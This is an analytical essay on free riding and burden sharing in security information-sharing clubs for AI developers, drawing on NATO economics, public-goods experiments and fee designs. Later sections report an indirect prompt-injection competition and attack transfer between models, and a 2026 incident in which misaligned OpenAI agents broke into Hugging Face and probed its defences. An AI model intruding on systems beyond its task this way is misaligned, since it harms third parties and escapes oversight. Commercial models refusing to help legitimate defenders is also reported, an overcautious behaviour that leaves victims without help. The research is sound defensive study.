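Sandler and Murdoch expected the imbalance to return, because peacekeeping abroad benefits every ally and only the largest were investing much in moving troops over long distances. It did return for a while. Sandler and Shimizu, in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, found that allies' payments stopped matching their benefits after 2002, and that the first sign of richer allies bearing some of the burden for poorer ones appeared in 2010. Zoroğlu (2025), in *Three Essays on Institutional Design and the Provision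 of Public Goods*, extended the figures and found that the correlation between income and the share spent on defence rose to a significant 0.39 in 2012, then fell to −0.09 by 2022.

Zoroğlu also compared allies after adjusting for income per head, and found a significant link between size and spending in most years from 2004 to 2017, at least by a lenient standard. But after a further adjustment for exposed borders, the link was not significant in any year. This second adjustment may remove some of the effect Olson's theory predicts, because a long border gives a country more to defend, which is part of what he meant by size.

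NATO is only one alliance, and the United States dominates it to an unusual degree. But a test of 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 also challenges the theory, according to *Free-Riding in Alliances*, a summary on the political science website PoliSciData.

### What a defence budget measures

Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, argue that comparing shares of income cannot show whether allies free ride. From 1956 to 1988 the United States spent almost 7.5 per cent of its income on defence, while the other allies averaged 2.1 per cent. But the United States had troops in 150 countries and roughly 80 per cent of the world's aircraft carriers, so it would have spent a larger share than Denmark even without NATO.

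They therefore studied changes in spending. For twelve allies, they estimated how much a country's defence budget grew with each 1 per cent rise in American spending, and with each 1 per cent rise in Soviet spending in years when the Soviet Union was outpacing the United States. They added the two responses together and counted a total below 1 as free riding, because an ally could reach 1 by fully matching either superpower or by partly matching both. The table gives the totals for eight of the twelve allies.

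| Ally | Response to American growth | Response to faster Soviet growth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 0.34 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| West Germany | −0.08 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Norway | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Denmark | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Italy | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Canada | 0.12 | −0.27 | −0.15 |
| France | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.25 |
| Britain | −0.07 | −0.30 | −0.36 |

By this standard every ally except Portugal was a free rider, although the result for West Germany was uncertain. This supports Olson and Zeckhauser's prediction that allies free ride, but their prediction that smaller allies do so more failed. The correlation between the size of an ally's economy and how much it free rode was close to zero, and Britain and France scored lower than Norway and Denmark. Location predicted free riding better than size did. With Portugal left out as an unusual case, allies that bordered the Soviet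 bloc or lay just across the sea from it free rode less.

The standard is demanding. A government that set its defence budget for purely domestic reasons, ignoring both superpowers, would score zero and count as a complete free rider. The standard also ignores starting points, as Plümper and Neumayer concede, so a country that spent almost nothing in 1956 could pass by matching American growth from then on. They also had to leave out Luxembourg, for lack of data, and Iceland, which has no army, two of the members with the most reason to leave defence to others. Their result is therefore better evidence about the difference between Denmark and Britain than about very small members.

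*A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*, by Kuokštytė and Kuokštis, estimated how far allies replace their own spending with that of others. Using figures up to 2021 for 27 members, they found that if all of a country's allies permanently raise their spending by 1 per cent, that country cuts its own by between 0.21 and 0.31 per cent over fifteen years, with hardly any of the cut in the first year.

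When its allies raise their defence spending by 1 per cent, a typical NATO member cuts its own by a fraction of 1 per cent. This is free riding, but far less than the example of Big and Little Atlantis would suggest. Denmark paid for less than 1 per cent of NATO's defence in the period that Plümper and Neumayer studied, so a 1 per cent increase by its allies would have been worth more than its entire budget. If Denmark had treated its allies' forces as a perfect substitute for its own, it could have responded to such an increase by disbanding its army. The typical cut is an average across members, so it doesn't show whether small allies cut more than large ones.

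Researchers also disagree about what to count besides defence budgets. When Sandler and Murdoch added peacekeeping and foreign aid to the figures for 1994 to 1997, the larger allies still did not carry a disproportionate burden. Sandler and Shimizu used a similar measure for later years and found that from 2004 the richer allies bore part of the poorer allies' burden. Kim and Sandler's *NATO Security Burden Sharing, 1991–2020* (2024) also combines the three kinds of spending, on the grounds that aid and peacekeeping calm conflicts that would otherwise threaten the alliance. RAND's *Burdensharing and Its Discontents* counts what allies provide as well as what they spend, including aircraft that can carry troops abroad. It estimates that the United States bears about 47 per cent of the total burden of collective defence in Europe and Asia, which is disproportionate but less so than some critics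 have claimed.

An AI club would have the same trouble deciding what counts as a contribution. One developer might send few findings but lend engineers to test other members' models, while another might send few but build a tool that everyone uses. A club that counted only findings would call both free riders.

### Small countries that outspend the United States

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, some of NATO's smallest economies have spent the largest shares of their income on defence. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, reports NATO's estimates for 2026: 5.33 per cent of national income for Lithuania, 5.11 for Estonia, 4.92 for Latvia and 4.68 for Poland. The United States is expected to spend a little over 3 per cent. Denmark and Norway also spent a larger share than the United States in 2025, according to the German broadcaster DW.

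The United States still accounts for most of NATO members' defence spending. ICDS puts US spending in 2026 at $850 billion, against about $634 billion for Canada and all the European allies together. The US share is therefore 57 per cent, while the same figures imply that it has about half of the members' combined income. In 1964 it had about 60 per cent of the income and paid 71 per cent of the spending. The gap between its share of spending and its share of income has therefore narrowed from about 11 percentage points to about 7.

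Small size does not explain who spends most now. Slovenia also has a small economy, and it is expected to spend 1.61 per cent, the lowest share of any ally with an army. Unlike Slovenia, the Baltic states and Poland border Russia. Krüger and Neugart, in *Contributing to the global public good*, tested the effect of location after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. For each NATO member that borders Russia or Ukraine, they built an artificial comparison country by blending others. The real countries raised their military spending more than the artificial ones.

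This counts against the idea that members with small economies give less, but it fits Olson's argument if size means stake, because Estonia has a small economy but a great deal to lose. It also fits the joint product model, because Estonian troops protect Estonia more than they protect distant allies such as Portugal. It is hard to separate the two explanations using budgets. Olson and Zeckhauser's model also describes governments that each decide alone, whereas the recent increases are not entirely voluntary. The allies agreed in 2025 to reach 5 per cent by 2035, including 1.5 per cent for related projects, and the United States has pressed the others to take over more of their own defence.

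The shift in 1967 suggests that how evenly an AI club appears to split its burden may depend on whether one measures research or sharing. A developer that tests its own models mostly protects itself, like an ally guarding its own front line, while a finding it has already made can protect every member, like the nuclear umbrella. The members could therefore spend similar shares of their income on research while one of them supplied most of the warnings.

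### Games with unequal players

In a laboratory, researchers can decide exactly how much each member has. In a standard experiment, players receive tokens and divide them between a private account and a common pot. Suppose four people play and every token in the pot pays each of them half a token. Someone who contributes a token loses half a token overall, but the group as a whole gains one.

Buckley and Croson (2006), in *Income and wealth heterogeneity in the voluntary provision of linear public goods*, formed groups in which two players received 25 tokens and two received 50. The poorer players contributed the same number of tokens as the richer ones, and therefore twice the share of what they had. The results did not fit models in which people care about others or models in which people dislike inequality. In a similar game with secondary school students, richer and poorer players contributed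 the same fraction of their tokens.

The rich did not give a larger share of what they had in either game, but this is weaker evidence against Olson than it appears. The players differ in wealth, but a token in the pot is worth the same to all of them. A player who cares only about winning tokens gives nothing, however many she starts with. Big Atlantis, by contrast, bought defence because each additional unit was worth more to it than to Little Atlantis.

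To create a Big Atlantis in this game, the researchers would have to raise one player's return above one token for each token she contributes. She would then gain by contributing everything, even if nobody else contributed anything, so the group would be privileged in Olson's sense. The main question would be whether the others gave less than they would have given without her, since her own contributions would show little.

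Buckley and Croson's result may mainly reflect what people consider fair. If people feel that everyone should contribute about the same amount, a club might settle on a custom such as one finding per member each month. A laboratory with ten researchers would find that much harder to keep up than one with a thousand. But students playing for small sums are a poor guide to how companies with lawyers and shareholders behave. The game also differs from a club because a player loses each token contributed, while a developer can still use a finding it has shared.

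### How to read a count of shared findings

A more direct test would count what each member of a security information-sharing group sent, using the group's records. But even a complete count could support opposite conclusions. As an invented example, suppose a club has three members.

| Member | Findings it holds | Findings it shares | Part of all findings shared | Part of its own findings shared |
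|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 80 | 40 | 70% | 50% |
| Middle-sized developer | 15 | 12 | 21% | 80% |
| Small developer | 5 | 5 | 9% | 100% |

The burden on each member depends on what it lost by sharing. The leader supplies 70 per cent of what the club receives and could complain that it gives more than its share. The small developer could answer that it has shared everything it knows, while the leader is keeping half of its findings to itself. Both would be correct about the figures, but neither figure measures the burden.

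NATO can at least compare an ally's spending with its income, but an information club normally can't compare what a member shares with what it has found. A small developer that sends nothing for a year might be free riding, or it might have searched hard and found nothing.

A club could use revenue or the number of safety researchers as a substitute for findings held, much as economists use national income for an ally's ability to pay. Revenue would be the worse choice, because a company with large sales and a small safety team would appear to be withholding findings. The number of researchers is a closer substitute, but companies disagree about who counts as a safety researcher, and a firm could make its record look better by changing its staff's job titles.

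Raw counts also favor members that send more items, even if those items are less useful. One member might send a hundred versions of a text string that defeats a model's safeguards, while another sends a single explanation of the weakness that makes them all work. The explanation is more useful, but it counts as one finding and the versions count as a hundred. A similar problem arises when several members report the same flaw, since the second report may add nothing even though its sender was still embarrassed to admit the flaw.

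The best evidence would come from cases in which the club already knows what information its members have. In 2026, for example, the testing vendor Irregular told several developers about the same problem, so each had something to report. A club could compare how soon large and small members reported such a problem and how much detail they gave. This comparison would leave out the findings a leader makes by itself, which it has the most reason to withhold.

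## Whether the leader has the least to learn

How much a developer can learn from the other members of a club depends on which flaws it has missed and whether any of them have found those flaws. A leader that supplies most of the club's findings may still learn a lot from many small partners, even if each partner is much worse at finding flaws than it is.

### A leader and ten small members

Suppose a club has one leader and ten small members, and their products all share the same 100 flaws. The leader finds each flaw with probability 0.8, and each small member finds it with probability 0.3. Suppose also that the searches are independent, so a small member is as likely to find a flaw the leader missed as one the leader found.

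The probability that all eleven members miss a flaw is

0.2 × 0.7<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.006.

If the members pool their findings, each will know about any given flaw with probability 0.994. Pooling therefore raises the share of flaws the leader knows about from 80% to about 99%, a gain of 19 percentage points, while each small member gains 69 points from a starting share of 30%.

By this count the leader learns the least, but it may also have far more customers and so lose more from each missed flaw. If a missed flaw costs the leader $10 million and a small member $1 million, pooling saves the leader about $194 million and each small member about $69 million. The leader saves more than a small member whenever a missed flaw costs it more than about 3.6 times as much.

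The small members also gain little from the leader. Without it, the ten of them would still find about 97 of the 100 flaws, so each learns of only about 2 more when it joins. The leader misses a given flaw with probability 0.2, about the same as four or five small members combined. The leader would lose more than they would by staying out of the club, since it would learn of 19 fewer flaws.

### When everyone misses the same flaws

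These results depend heavily on members finding flaws independently. If small developers search with published methods that the leader has already used, they will tend to find the easy flaws and miss the ones the leader missed. At the extreme, they find only flaws the leader already knows, so the leader stays at 80 flaws while each small member still gains 50.

The table shows some cases in between. In every row, a small member finds 30 flaws on average by itself. The rows differ only in the member's chance of finding flaws the leader missed.

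| Small member's chance of finding a flaw the leader missed | Flaws known after pooling | Leader's gain | Leader's saving | Each small member's gain | Each small member's saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.4 | 19.4 | $194 million | 69.4 | $69 million |
| 5% | 88.0 | 8.0 | $80 million | 58.0 | $58 million |
| 1% | 81.9 | 1.9 | $19 million | 51.9 | $52 million |
| 0% | 80.0 | 0 | $0 | 50.0 | $50 million |

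Even at 5 per cent, the leader saves more than a small member does. The two savings are equal at about 3 per cent.

The small members may also duplicate one another. If all ten run the same tests and find the same 30 flaws, the leader learns no more from them than from one member, and its gain in the top row falls from 19 flaws to 6. Three members that each search in a different way would bring it 13. The leader also gains less if the products differ. If only half of its flaws exist in the other members' products, their findings can cover at most half of what it has missed.

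A leader could roughly estimate how much it would learn from other members by comparing lists with one small member, perhaps through an intermediary. If the searches are independent, about 6 of the small member's 30 findings will be new to the leader. If none are new, the leader has little to learn from that member, but it does learn that somebody with modest resources can find those 30 flaws, which makes fixing them more urgent.

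### Total effort, best effort and weakest member

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had usually assumed the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions, as it is for Big and Little Atlantis. For some goods, the amount depends instead on the smallest contribution (the *weakest-link* rule) or the largest (the *best-shot* rule). Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the three cases with a city's defences. The strength of a single wall may depend on the builders' total effort. If the wall varies in height, the city's safety depends on the wall's lowest point. If there are several walls, only the highest one matters.

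Suppose three developers do 8, 3 and 2 units of safety work. The club gets 13 units if the good depends on total effort, 8 if it depends on the best effort, and 2 if it depends on the weakest effort. One more unit of work by the leader raises the total to 14 and the best effort to 9, but leaves the weakest effort at 2. One more unit by the smallest developer raises the total and the weakest effort, but leaves the best effort at 8.

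Findings can fit any of the three cases. Individual flaws are close to the total-effort case when members search independently, because each extra search turns up something new. Records of rare accidents also fit that case, since ten firms that have each had one near miss may together see a pattern that none could see alone.

A technique for making a model refuse dangerous requests and an explanation of why a whole family of attacks works are both closer to the best-shot case. Once a club has the best technique, the second-best adds little. If the leader always has the best one, it learns nothing, as in the bottom row of the table.

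The weakest-link case covers findings that protect the club only if every member acts on them or keeps them secret. One careless member can leak a dangerous method of attack, and one developer whose test models escape onto the internet can lead to new rules for all the others. In this case, the leader's main reason to share is to protect itself rather than to learn.

Varian also shows which party does the work. In his model, each of two parties receives a value v if the system works and bears a cost c for each unit of effort. Under total effort or best shot, the party with the higher ratio of v to c does everything, as Big Atlantis did, even if the other party could do it at a lower cost. Suppose a large developer has a v of 100 and a c of 10, while a specialist laboratory has a v of 20 and a c of 4. The developer's ratio is 10 and the laboratory's is 5, so the developer does all the work,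 although the laboratory could do it for less than half the cost.

Under the weakest-link rule, neither party gains by doing more than the other, so the party with the lower ratio sets the limit for both. They may settle below that limit if each expects little from the other. A leader can't raise the limit by working harder, but it might by sharing findings that lower c, the cost of precautions, for the weakest member. In Varian's model, adding firms makes a group more reliable under total effort, because it is more likely to include one with very low costs, but less reliable under weakest link, because it is also more likely to include one with very high costs.

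Hirshleifer concluded that groups fall furthest short of the ideal amount under best shot and come closer to it under weakest link. In Varian's simpler model, best shot and total effort give the same result. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had players move in turn, and the results strongly supported the prediction that people free ride most under best shot and least under weakest link. Free riding on research could therefore be worst for new safety techniques, where a leader also has the least to learn.

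### Two leading developers test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models.

Each company's models did better on some tests. The Claude models were slightly better at keeping to their original instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety training. On a test of whether models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false claims. Each company might therefore have learned something from how the other avoided weaknesses that its own models had.

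OpenAI's account suggests that it learned a modest amount. Most of the problems that Anthropic found in OpenAI's models matched work already under way at OpenAI, such as reducing sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A few of Anthropic's tests covered subjects that OpenAI had not prioritised, including whistleblowing by a model. However, a company has a reason to say that it already knew about its faults. The two developers were also close to equals, so the exercise is poor evidence of what either would learn from a much smaller firm.

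One of the tests offers limited evidence of how far flaws overlap between developers' models. OpenAI took conversations that its human testers had earlier used to make particular models break their instructions, and replayed them word for word to the Claude models. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 resisted them better than o3 did. OpenAI expected this because its testers had developed the conversations against its own models. Part of what a developer knows about flaws is thus specific to its own products, so a rival would gain less from a copy of the developer's list of flaws than its length suggests.

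### Whether an attack on one model works on another

Better evidence comes from a public competition in which people tried to trick AI agents with instructions hidden in emails, web pages and code. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The researchers then tried each of 2,679 successful attacks on the other models.

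| Attacks that had worked on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to trick. Attacks that beat it usually worked on the other models too, while attacks that beat an easy target such as Qwen almost never worked on it. Its maker therefore had findings that would have helped all its rivals, but it would have learned little of use from theirs. This pattern is closer to the bottom rows of the pooling table than to the top.

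The pattern rests on only 44 attacks against Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues also warn that the results may exaggerate how well attacks transfer, because participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on others. But the gap between 44 per cent and zero is too wide for either problem to explain easily.

Even so, Anthropic could learn from attacks on other models. In the rerun, about 67 attacks, or 2.5 per cent of the whole set, worked on Opus 4.5. Only 44 of the set had originally beaten that model, so at least 20 of the successes must have been attacks on other models, though some may have repeated the same text. A small contributor can also find something important. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 test situations.

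The developer with the most advanced product also need not have the most robust model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well on a difficult science test, yet attackers succeeded in 8.5 per cent of attempts against it, a higher rate than for any other model. Across all the models, the link between capability and robustness was weak and not statistically significant. So a developer could lead the market and still have much to learn about this kind of flaw.

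The competition's organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on models that anyone can download. Only the British and American governments' AI institutes received all the attacks. Anthropic's rivals therefore don't get the attacks on Opus 4.5, which would probably have been the most useful to them. Anthropic doesn't get the attacks on its rivals' closed models, but few of those attacks would have worked on its best model.

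Other research also finds that different developers' models share many flaws. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found that successful attacks transferred widely in an earlier competition, and *Climbing the Hill* (2026) found strong transfer between newer models from different companies. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that attacks developed on one freely available model often worked on closed models from leading companies, although those developed on weaker open models tended to fail on the largest one. A small laboratory that can afford to study only open models might therefore still find flaws that matter to a leader.

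All this research measures whether two products have the same flaw. A leader that already knows about the flaw learns nothing from a rival's report, however well the attack works on its model, and outsiders can't see what the leader knows. If attacks transfer between products at a high rate, there is something worth sharing, but the rate is only an upper limit on how much the leader would learn.

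### What Hugging Face knew in July 2026

A leader may know less about what its models do on other people's computers than about how they respond to attacks. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company had detected and stopped the intrusion but did not know which model the agent ran on.

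OpenAI, the model's developer, did not know either. According to its later technical report, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, which its staff did not at first connect with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face login credentials among files they had preserved and contacted the company again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI concluded that its models were probably responsible and said so publicly on 21 July.

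Hugging Face could see what the intruder had done but not who was running it, and OpenAI didn't know that its misbehaving models had broken into another company. OpenAI's own alarm had already alerted it to the misbehavior, so it might have made the connection without help, but Hugging Face's records let it do so within a day.

The leading developers also learned that their safeguards could block defenders. Hugging Face had tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the records of the attack, but the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used a freely available model instead and told the developers about the problem. OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access to its models (OpenAI, 2026). A developer testing its own safeguards could easily miss this flaw, because it shows up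 only when a real victim needs help.

Fortune (2026) reported in late July that Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, to which OpenAI had contributed, while OpenAI had released a short update and promised more. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, according to *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* (Washenko, 2026). The delay does not necessarily show reluctance, since OpenAI had to reconstruct what its models had done across its own network as well. But for about a month, other developers had a more detailed account from Hugging Face than from OpenAI, whose models had caused the damage.

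Outsiders made further discoveries after that. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that an independent researcher found signs that OpenAI's agents had tested Hugging Face's defences as early as May. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the May event and privately told Hugging Face about the researcher's findings. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that in another case, involving the software repository RubyGems, OpenAI's staff realised its AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found the activity.

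OpenAI's interpretation of the finding also changed. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that, to solve hard tasks, the models had adopted strategies their developers did not intend. If a club had sent the original warning only to members' security teams, it would not have reached the researchers who study that behaviour.

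These outsiders knew something OpenAI didn't because they were looking at different computers, and none of them needed to match its skill at testing models. This is the opposite of the case in the pooling example where small members find only what the leader already knows. A club of only leading developers would leave out the firms most likely to have such evidence, including website operators, cloud providers and large customers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 experts ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance among priorities for AI security. The proposed systems would include other industries and governments as well as AI developers.

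OpenAI could read Hugging Face's public announcement without sharing anything in return. The more useful evidence came on 20 July, after OpenAI had told Hugging Face about the credentials it had found.

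## What can compensate the largest member

A leader that learns little from the other members, and would suffer little from their accidents, will share only if it gets something else in return. In the example that introduced the rule for sharing, the compensation had to be worth more than $30 million. The other members or a government could provide it. Many forms of compensation reward a developer for passing on findings it already has but give it no reason to look for new ones.

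### Splitting the cost of every unit

In the Atlantis example, Big bought 8 units of defence and Little rode free. Suppose they agree to split the cost of every unit 2 to 1. A unit costs 4, so Big pays 2.67 and Little pays 1.33. Big wants to buy until 12 − q = 2.67, and Little until 6 − q/2 = 1.33. Both equations give 9.33 units, which is also the amount with the greatest combined net benefit. The two agree because each pays for a unit in proportion to what that unit is worth to it. With an even split, Big would want 10 units and Little only 8. Olson and Zeckhauser showed that an alliance needs cost shares to match benefits in this way to buy the right amount.

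| Arrangement | Units protecting each | Big's net gain | Little's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little stands alone | Big 8, Little 4 | 32 | 4 |
| Little rides free | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| Cost split 2 to 1 | 9.33 | 43.6 | 21.8 |
| Cost split 3 to 1 | 9 | 40.5 | 24.8 |

Little would rather keep its free ride, but it will accept the 2 to 1 split if the alternative is standing alone. Little will therefore share the cost only if Big can exclude it. If the units are findings, Big can withhold them from Little at no loss to itself.

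Little also has a reason to understate its interest. Nobody else knows exactly what a unit is worth to it, so it might claim to value each one a third as much as Big does, instead of half as much. Under the resulting 3 to 1 split, Big would stop at 9 units and Little would gain another 3. A small developer could similarly understate how much it values safety findings, and the club would struggle to disprove the claim.

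The more a leader would suffer from a rival's accident, the less able it is to make that rival pay by threatening to exclude it. Suppose again that each finding Little uses spares Big 0.5 in fallout, and that sending one costs Big 0.1. Big gains 3.2 by giving away its 8 findings. If Big shuts Little out, Little makes 4 findings of its own, which spare Big 2, so exclusion costs Big only 1.2. Little might well believe the threat, because Big stands to gain 11.6 from the split. But if each finding spares Big 3, and Big still makes 8 of them, exclusion costs Big 11.2.

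A leader might get around this by sending plain warnings to everyone and charging only for methods that mainly improve a product, such as a way to refuse fewer harmless requests. Withholding such a method would hurt a rival's sales without making an accident much more likely. But the rival would then be paying for commercial know-how and would still get the warnings for free.

NATO has tried cost sharing on a small part of its spending. Its members paid for most of their forces separately but divided the cost of common pipelines, supply depots and similar facilities by negotiated percentages. In Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1960, the United States had 63 per cent of the members' combined income and paid 74 per cent of their combined military budgets, but only 37 per cent of the shared infrastructure. Norway had about 0.5 per cent of the income and paid 2.2 per cent of the infrastructure.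 Across the 14 members, countries with larger national incomes tended to spend a smaller share of them on infrastructure (a correlation of −0.538), the reverse of the pattern for defence as a whole.

The percentages probably don't fully explain why the smaller allies contributed. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that the facilities were all in continental Europe, that they eventually became the property of the host countries, and that building them brought in foreign currency. The sums were also small enough for a minor ally to buy some prestige cheaply. Smaller allies may therefore have paid willingly, without any threat of exclusion. An AI club couldn't count on its smaller members to do the same.

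The economist Thomas Schelling suggested fixing each ally's percentage share of the alliance's spending and leaving the total open. An ally with a 10 per cent share would get ten dollars' worth of forces for each dollar it spent. The same rule would suit a joint fund for AI safety research, because members would be paying for findings that nobody had made yet. It suits existing findings less well, because rivals' only reason to refund the leader's past spending is to gain access.

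### Fees that rise with size

Many clubs charge large members more than small ones. FS-ISAC, the sharing centre that the American financial industry set up in 1999, offers more services in its more expensive membership tiers. In 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, the tiers ranged from a free one with limited benefits to a platinum one at $49,950 a year. Despite the free tier, 60 per cent of large banking organisations in New York State belonged to FS-ISAC, against 25 per cent of small ones.

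Fees like these can keep an office running, but they are far too small to pay a leader for its findings. FS-ISAC would need about 600 platinum members to raise $30 million. If the leader is also the biggest firm, scaled fees add to its burden, because it pays the highest fee as well as supplying most of the findings. Scaled fees can compensate a leader only if the club passes the money on to it and other members are richer than it is. A conglomerate with large sales and few findings could then help to pay for a small laboratory's excellent testing team.

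Liu, Zafar and Au (2013), in *Rethinking FS-ISAC*, modelled how different fees affect sharing between two firms. Each firm divides a fixed security budget between technology and a membership fee, and loses some reputation when it discloses a weakness. If membership is free, either nobody shares or only one firm does. That firm is the one with more assets to protect relative to what it loses by disclosing, much as Olson would expect. If the fee and the service both rise with a firm's assets, a large firm already receives more information, so it has less reason to share and may become the free rider. If each firm pays for the amount of information it requests, neither shares anything.

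The prediction that neither firm shares is the least convincing. It arises because the price of a piece of information stays the same however much members contribute, so a firm's own sharing doesn't affect what it can buy. The equations let a firm buy the same amount even when the pool is nearly empty, which can't be right. But Liu and colleagues' main criticism doesn't depend on this. All three fees charge members for belonging or receiving, regardless of what they give.

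A club can use its fees to fund research. SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers, did this with money from its members and from DARPA, the US defence research agency. It spent $990 million between 1988 and 1992, according to GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress. About $371 million of this went to outside research and development, and $349 million to building and running its own facilities. Because the consortium had paid for the work, it did not have to persuade a leading firm to hand over the results.

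The economists Irwin and Klenow found that members spent slightly less on their own research, relative to sales, after joining. According to *SEMATECH Revisited*, the effect was only marginally significant, and Irwin and Klenow took it to mean that members had stopped duplicating one another's work. Free riding on the consortium would also have reduced members' spending, so the figures alone can't rule it out.

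Members can also stop paying when money is short. Samsung and LG left a sister programme of the later International SEMATECH because of financial difficulties, one of its vice-presidents told Semiconductor Digest. The exact dues were secret, but the two programmes together had 15 member companies and a budget of about $80 million, which averages a little over $5 million per company. That is about a hundred times the price of a platinum membership in FS-ISAC, and closer to what a serious AI safety research fund would need.

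### Votes and the agenda

A club with no money to spare can offer its leader influence. Some industry bodies already give certain members more say than others. SEMI (2019), an association of companies in the chip-making supply chain, bases its dues on annual sales and gives votes only to corporate members. In the lowest sales band, corporate members paid $2,675 a year, while non-voting associates paid $1,240. Members on the governing council of SEMI's climate consortium can adopt new lines of work and set the annual agenda, according to SEMI.

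Setting the agenda could be worth a good deal to an AI developer. It might direct the club's research towards the dangers that worry it most, or make its testing method the standard so that it would not have to change. It could also influence which firms the club admits. These benefits would not appear in the club's accounts, and the smaller members might not mind much if they had no strong views on the agenda and would otherwise lose access to the leader's findings.

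Olson and Zeckhauser discussed such trades in NATO, where some countries might supply extra forces in return for more influence over policy. They noted that an ally that gets the policy it wants values the alliance more and therefore provides more, while an ally that has given up control values it less and provides less. Giving a leader more votes could therefore lead it to contribute more findings and everyone else to contribute fewer.

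Votes also tend to be worth most to the leader when they do the most harm to its rivals. If the leader chooses a safety test that its own models already pass, its rivals must spend money to catch up, and customers may conclude that the leader's products are safer than they are. The smaller members could limit this harm by giving the leader control over the research agenda but not over standards or admissions. Votes encourage sharing only if members earn them by sharing. If votes depend on fees or sales instead, a leader can keep its influence while sharing very little.

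### Payments for findings

The other members could pay the leader. *Incentivizing Inclusive Contributions in Model Sharing Markets* (2025) describes a market in which organisations buy and sell trained models, and a member that has nothing to gain from anyone else's data can take part only as a seller. In *A Coopetitive-Compatible Data Generation Framework for Cross-silo Federated Learning* (2025), competitors pay one another according to how much each one's data improves a model they train together. Both schemes need a way to measure the value of what a member shares. For a shared model, this can be the change in accuracy from each member's data, but there is no comparable score for a warning.

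A club could instead pay a flat price for each finding. Suppose three members each put $10 million into a pool and split it in proportion to the findings each supplies. A leader with 80 of the 100 findings takes out $24 million, for a net gain of $14 million. A middle-sized developer with 15 findings loses $5.5 million, and a small one with 5 loses $8.5 million. To give the leader a net $30 million, each member would have to put in about $21.4 million, and the small developer's loss would grow to about $18 million. The leader would then be exploiting the small developer, which might leave. Contributions scaled to revenue would be easier for the small developer to bear.

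Paying members for each flaw they report rewards research as well as sharing. It also gives them a reason to split one discovery into several reports or submit trivial flaws. Gordon and colleagues list payments based on the amount of sharing as a possible remedy for free riding, but warn that badly designed incentives could even encourage security breaches. They recommend more formal checks on what members report.

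### Ziv's charge for reporting

Some economists have looked for payments that make members tell the truth when nobody can check their reports. In 1993 Amir Ziv studied a trade association whose members tell one another their production costs and then decide how much to produce. Each member wants to look like a low-cost producer, because its rivals will then expect it to produce a lot and cut their own output. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn explain in *An Economics Perspective on the Sharing of Information Related to Security Breaches* that Ziv's solution was to charge members for their reports, charging more for a lower reported cost. The money can go to the other members, so the association as a whole loses less.

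Suppose, with invented figures, that a low-cost firm gains $5 million when its rivals know its costs are low, because it sells a lot and so benefits greatly when they cut back. A high-cost firm that pretends to have low costs gains only $3 million. A $4 million charge for reporting low costs would then deter the high-cost firm from lying, while the low-cost firm would still gain $1 million by reporting truthfully.

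Such a charge works because everyone knows which way members are tempted to lie. Members of an information club are tempted to stay silent, so the charge would have to fall on those that report nothing. But a developer that had searched hard and found no flaws would then pay the same as one hiding twenty. Ziv's method separates the two kinds of firm because an honest report is worth more to one than to the other. A club would need some similar difference between developers with flaws to hide and developers with none to report, and it isn't obvious what that would be.

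### Insurance as a reward for sharing

Liu and colleagues proposed that FS-ISAC replace its fees with insurance. Every member would pay the same premium, equal to the members' average expected loss from security breaches, and would get access to all the shared information. The premiums would compensate members that suffered breaches. A member that helped others avoid losses would lower the average, and therefore its own premium, so it would have a reason to share.

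They preferred this to fining a firm for all the other firms' losses, a remedy Varian had suggested for unreliable systems. They thought that firms would refuse to join a club that could impose such large fines, and that victims who received the money might stop trying to avoid attacks.

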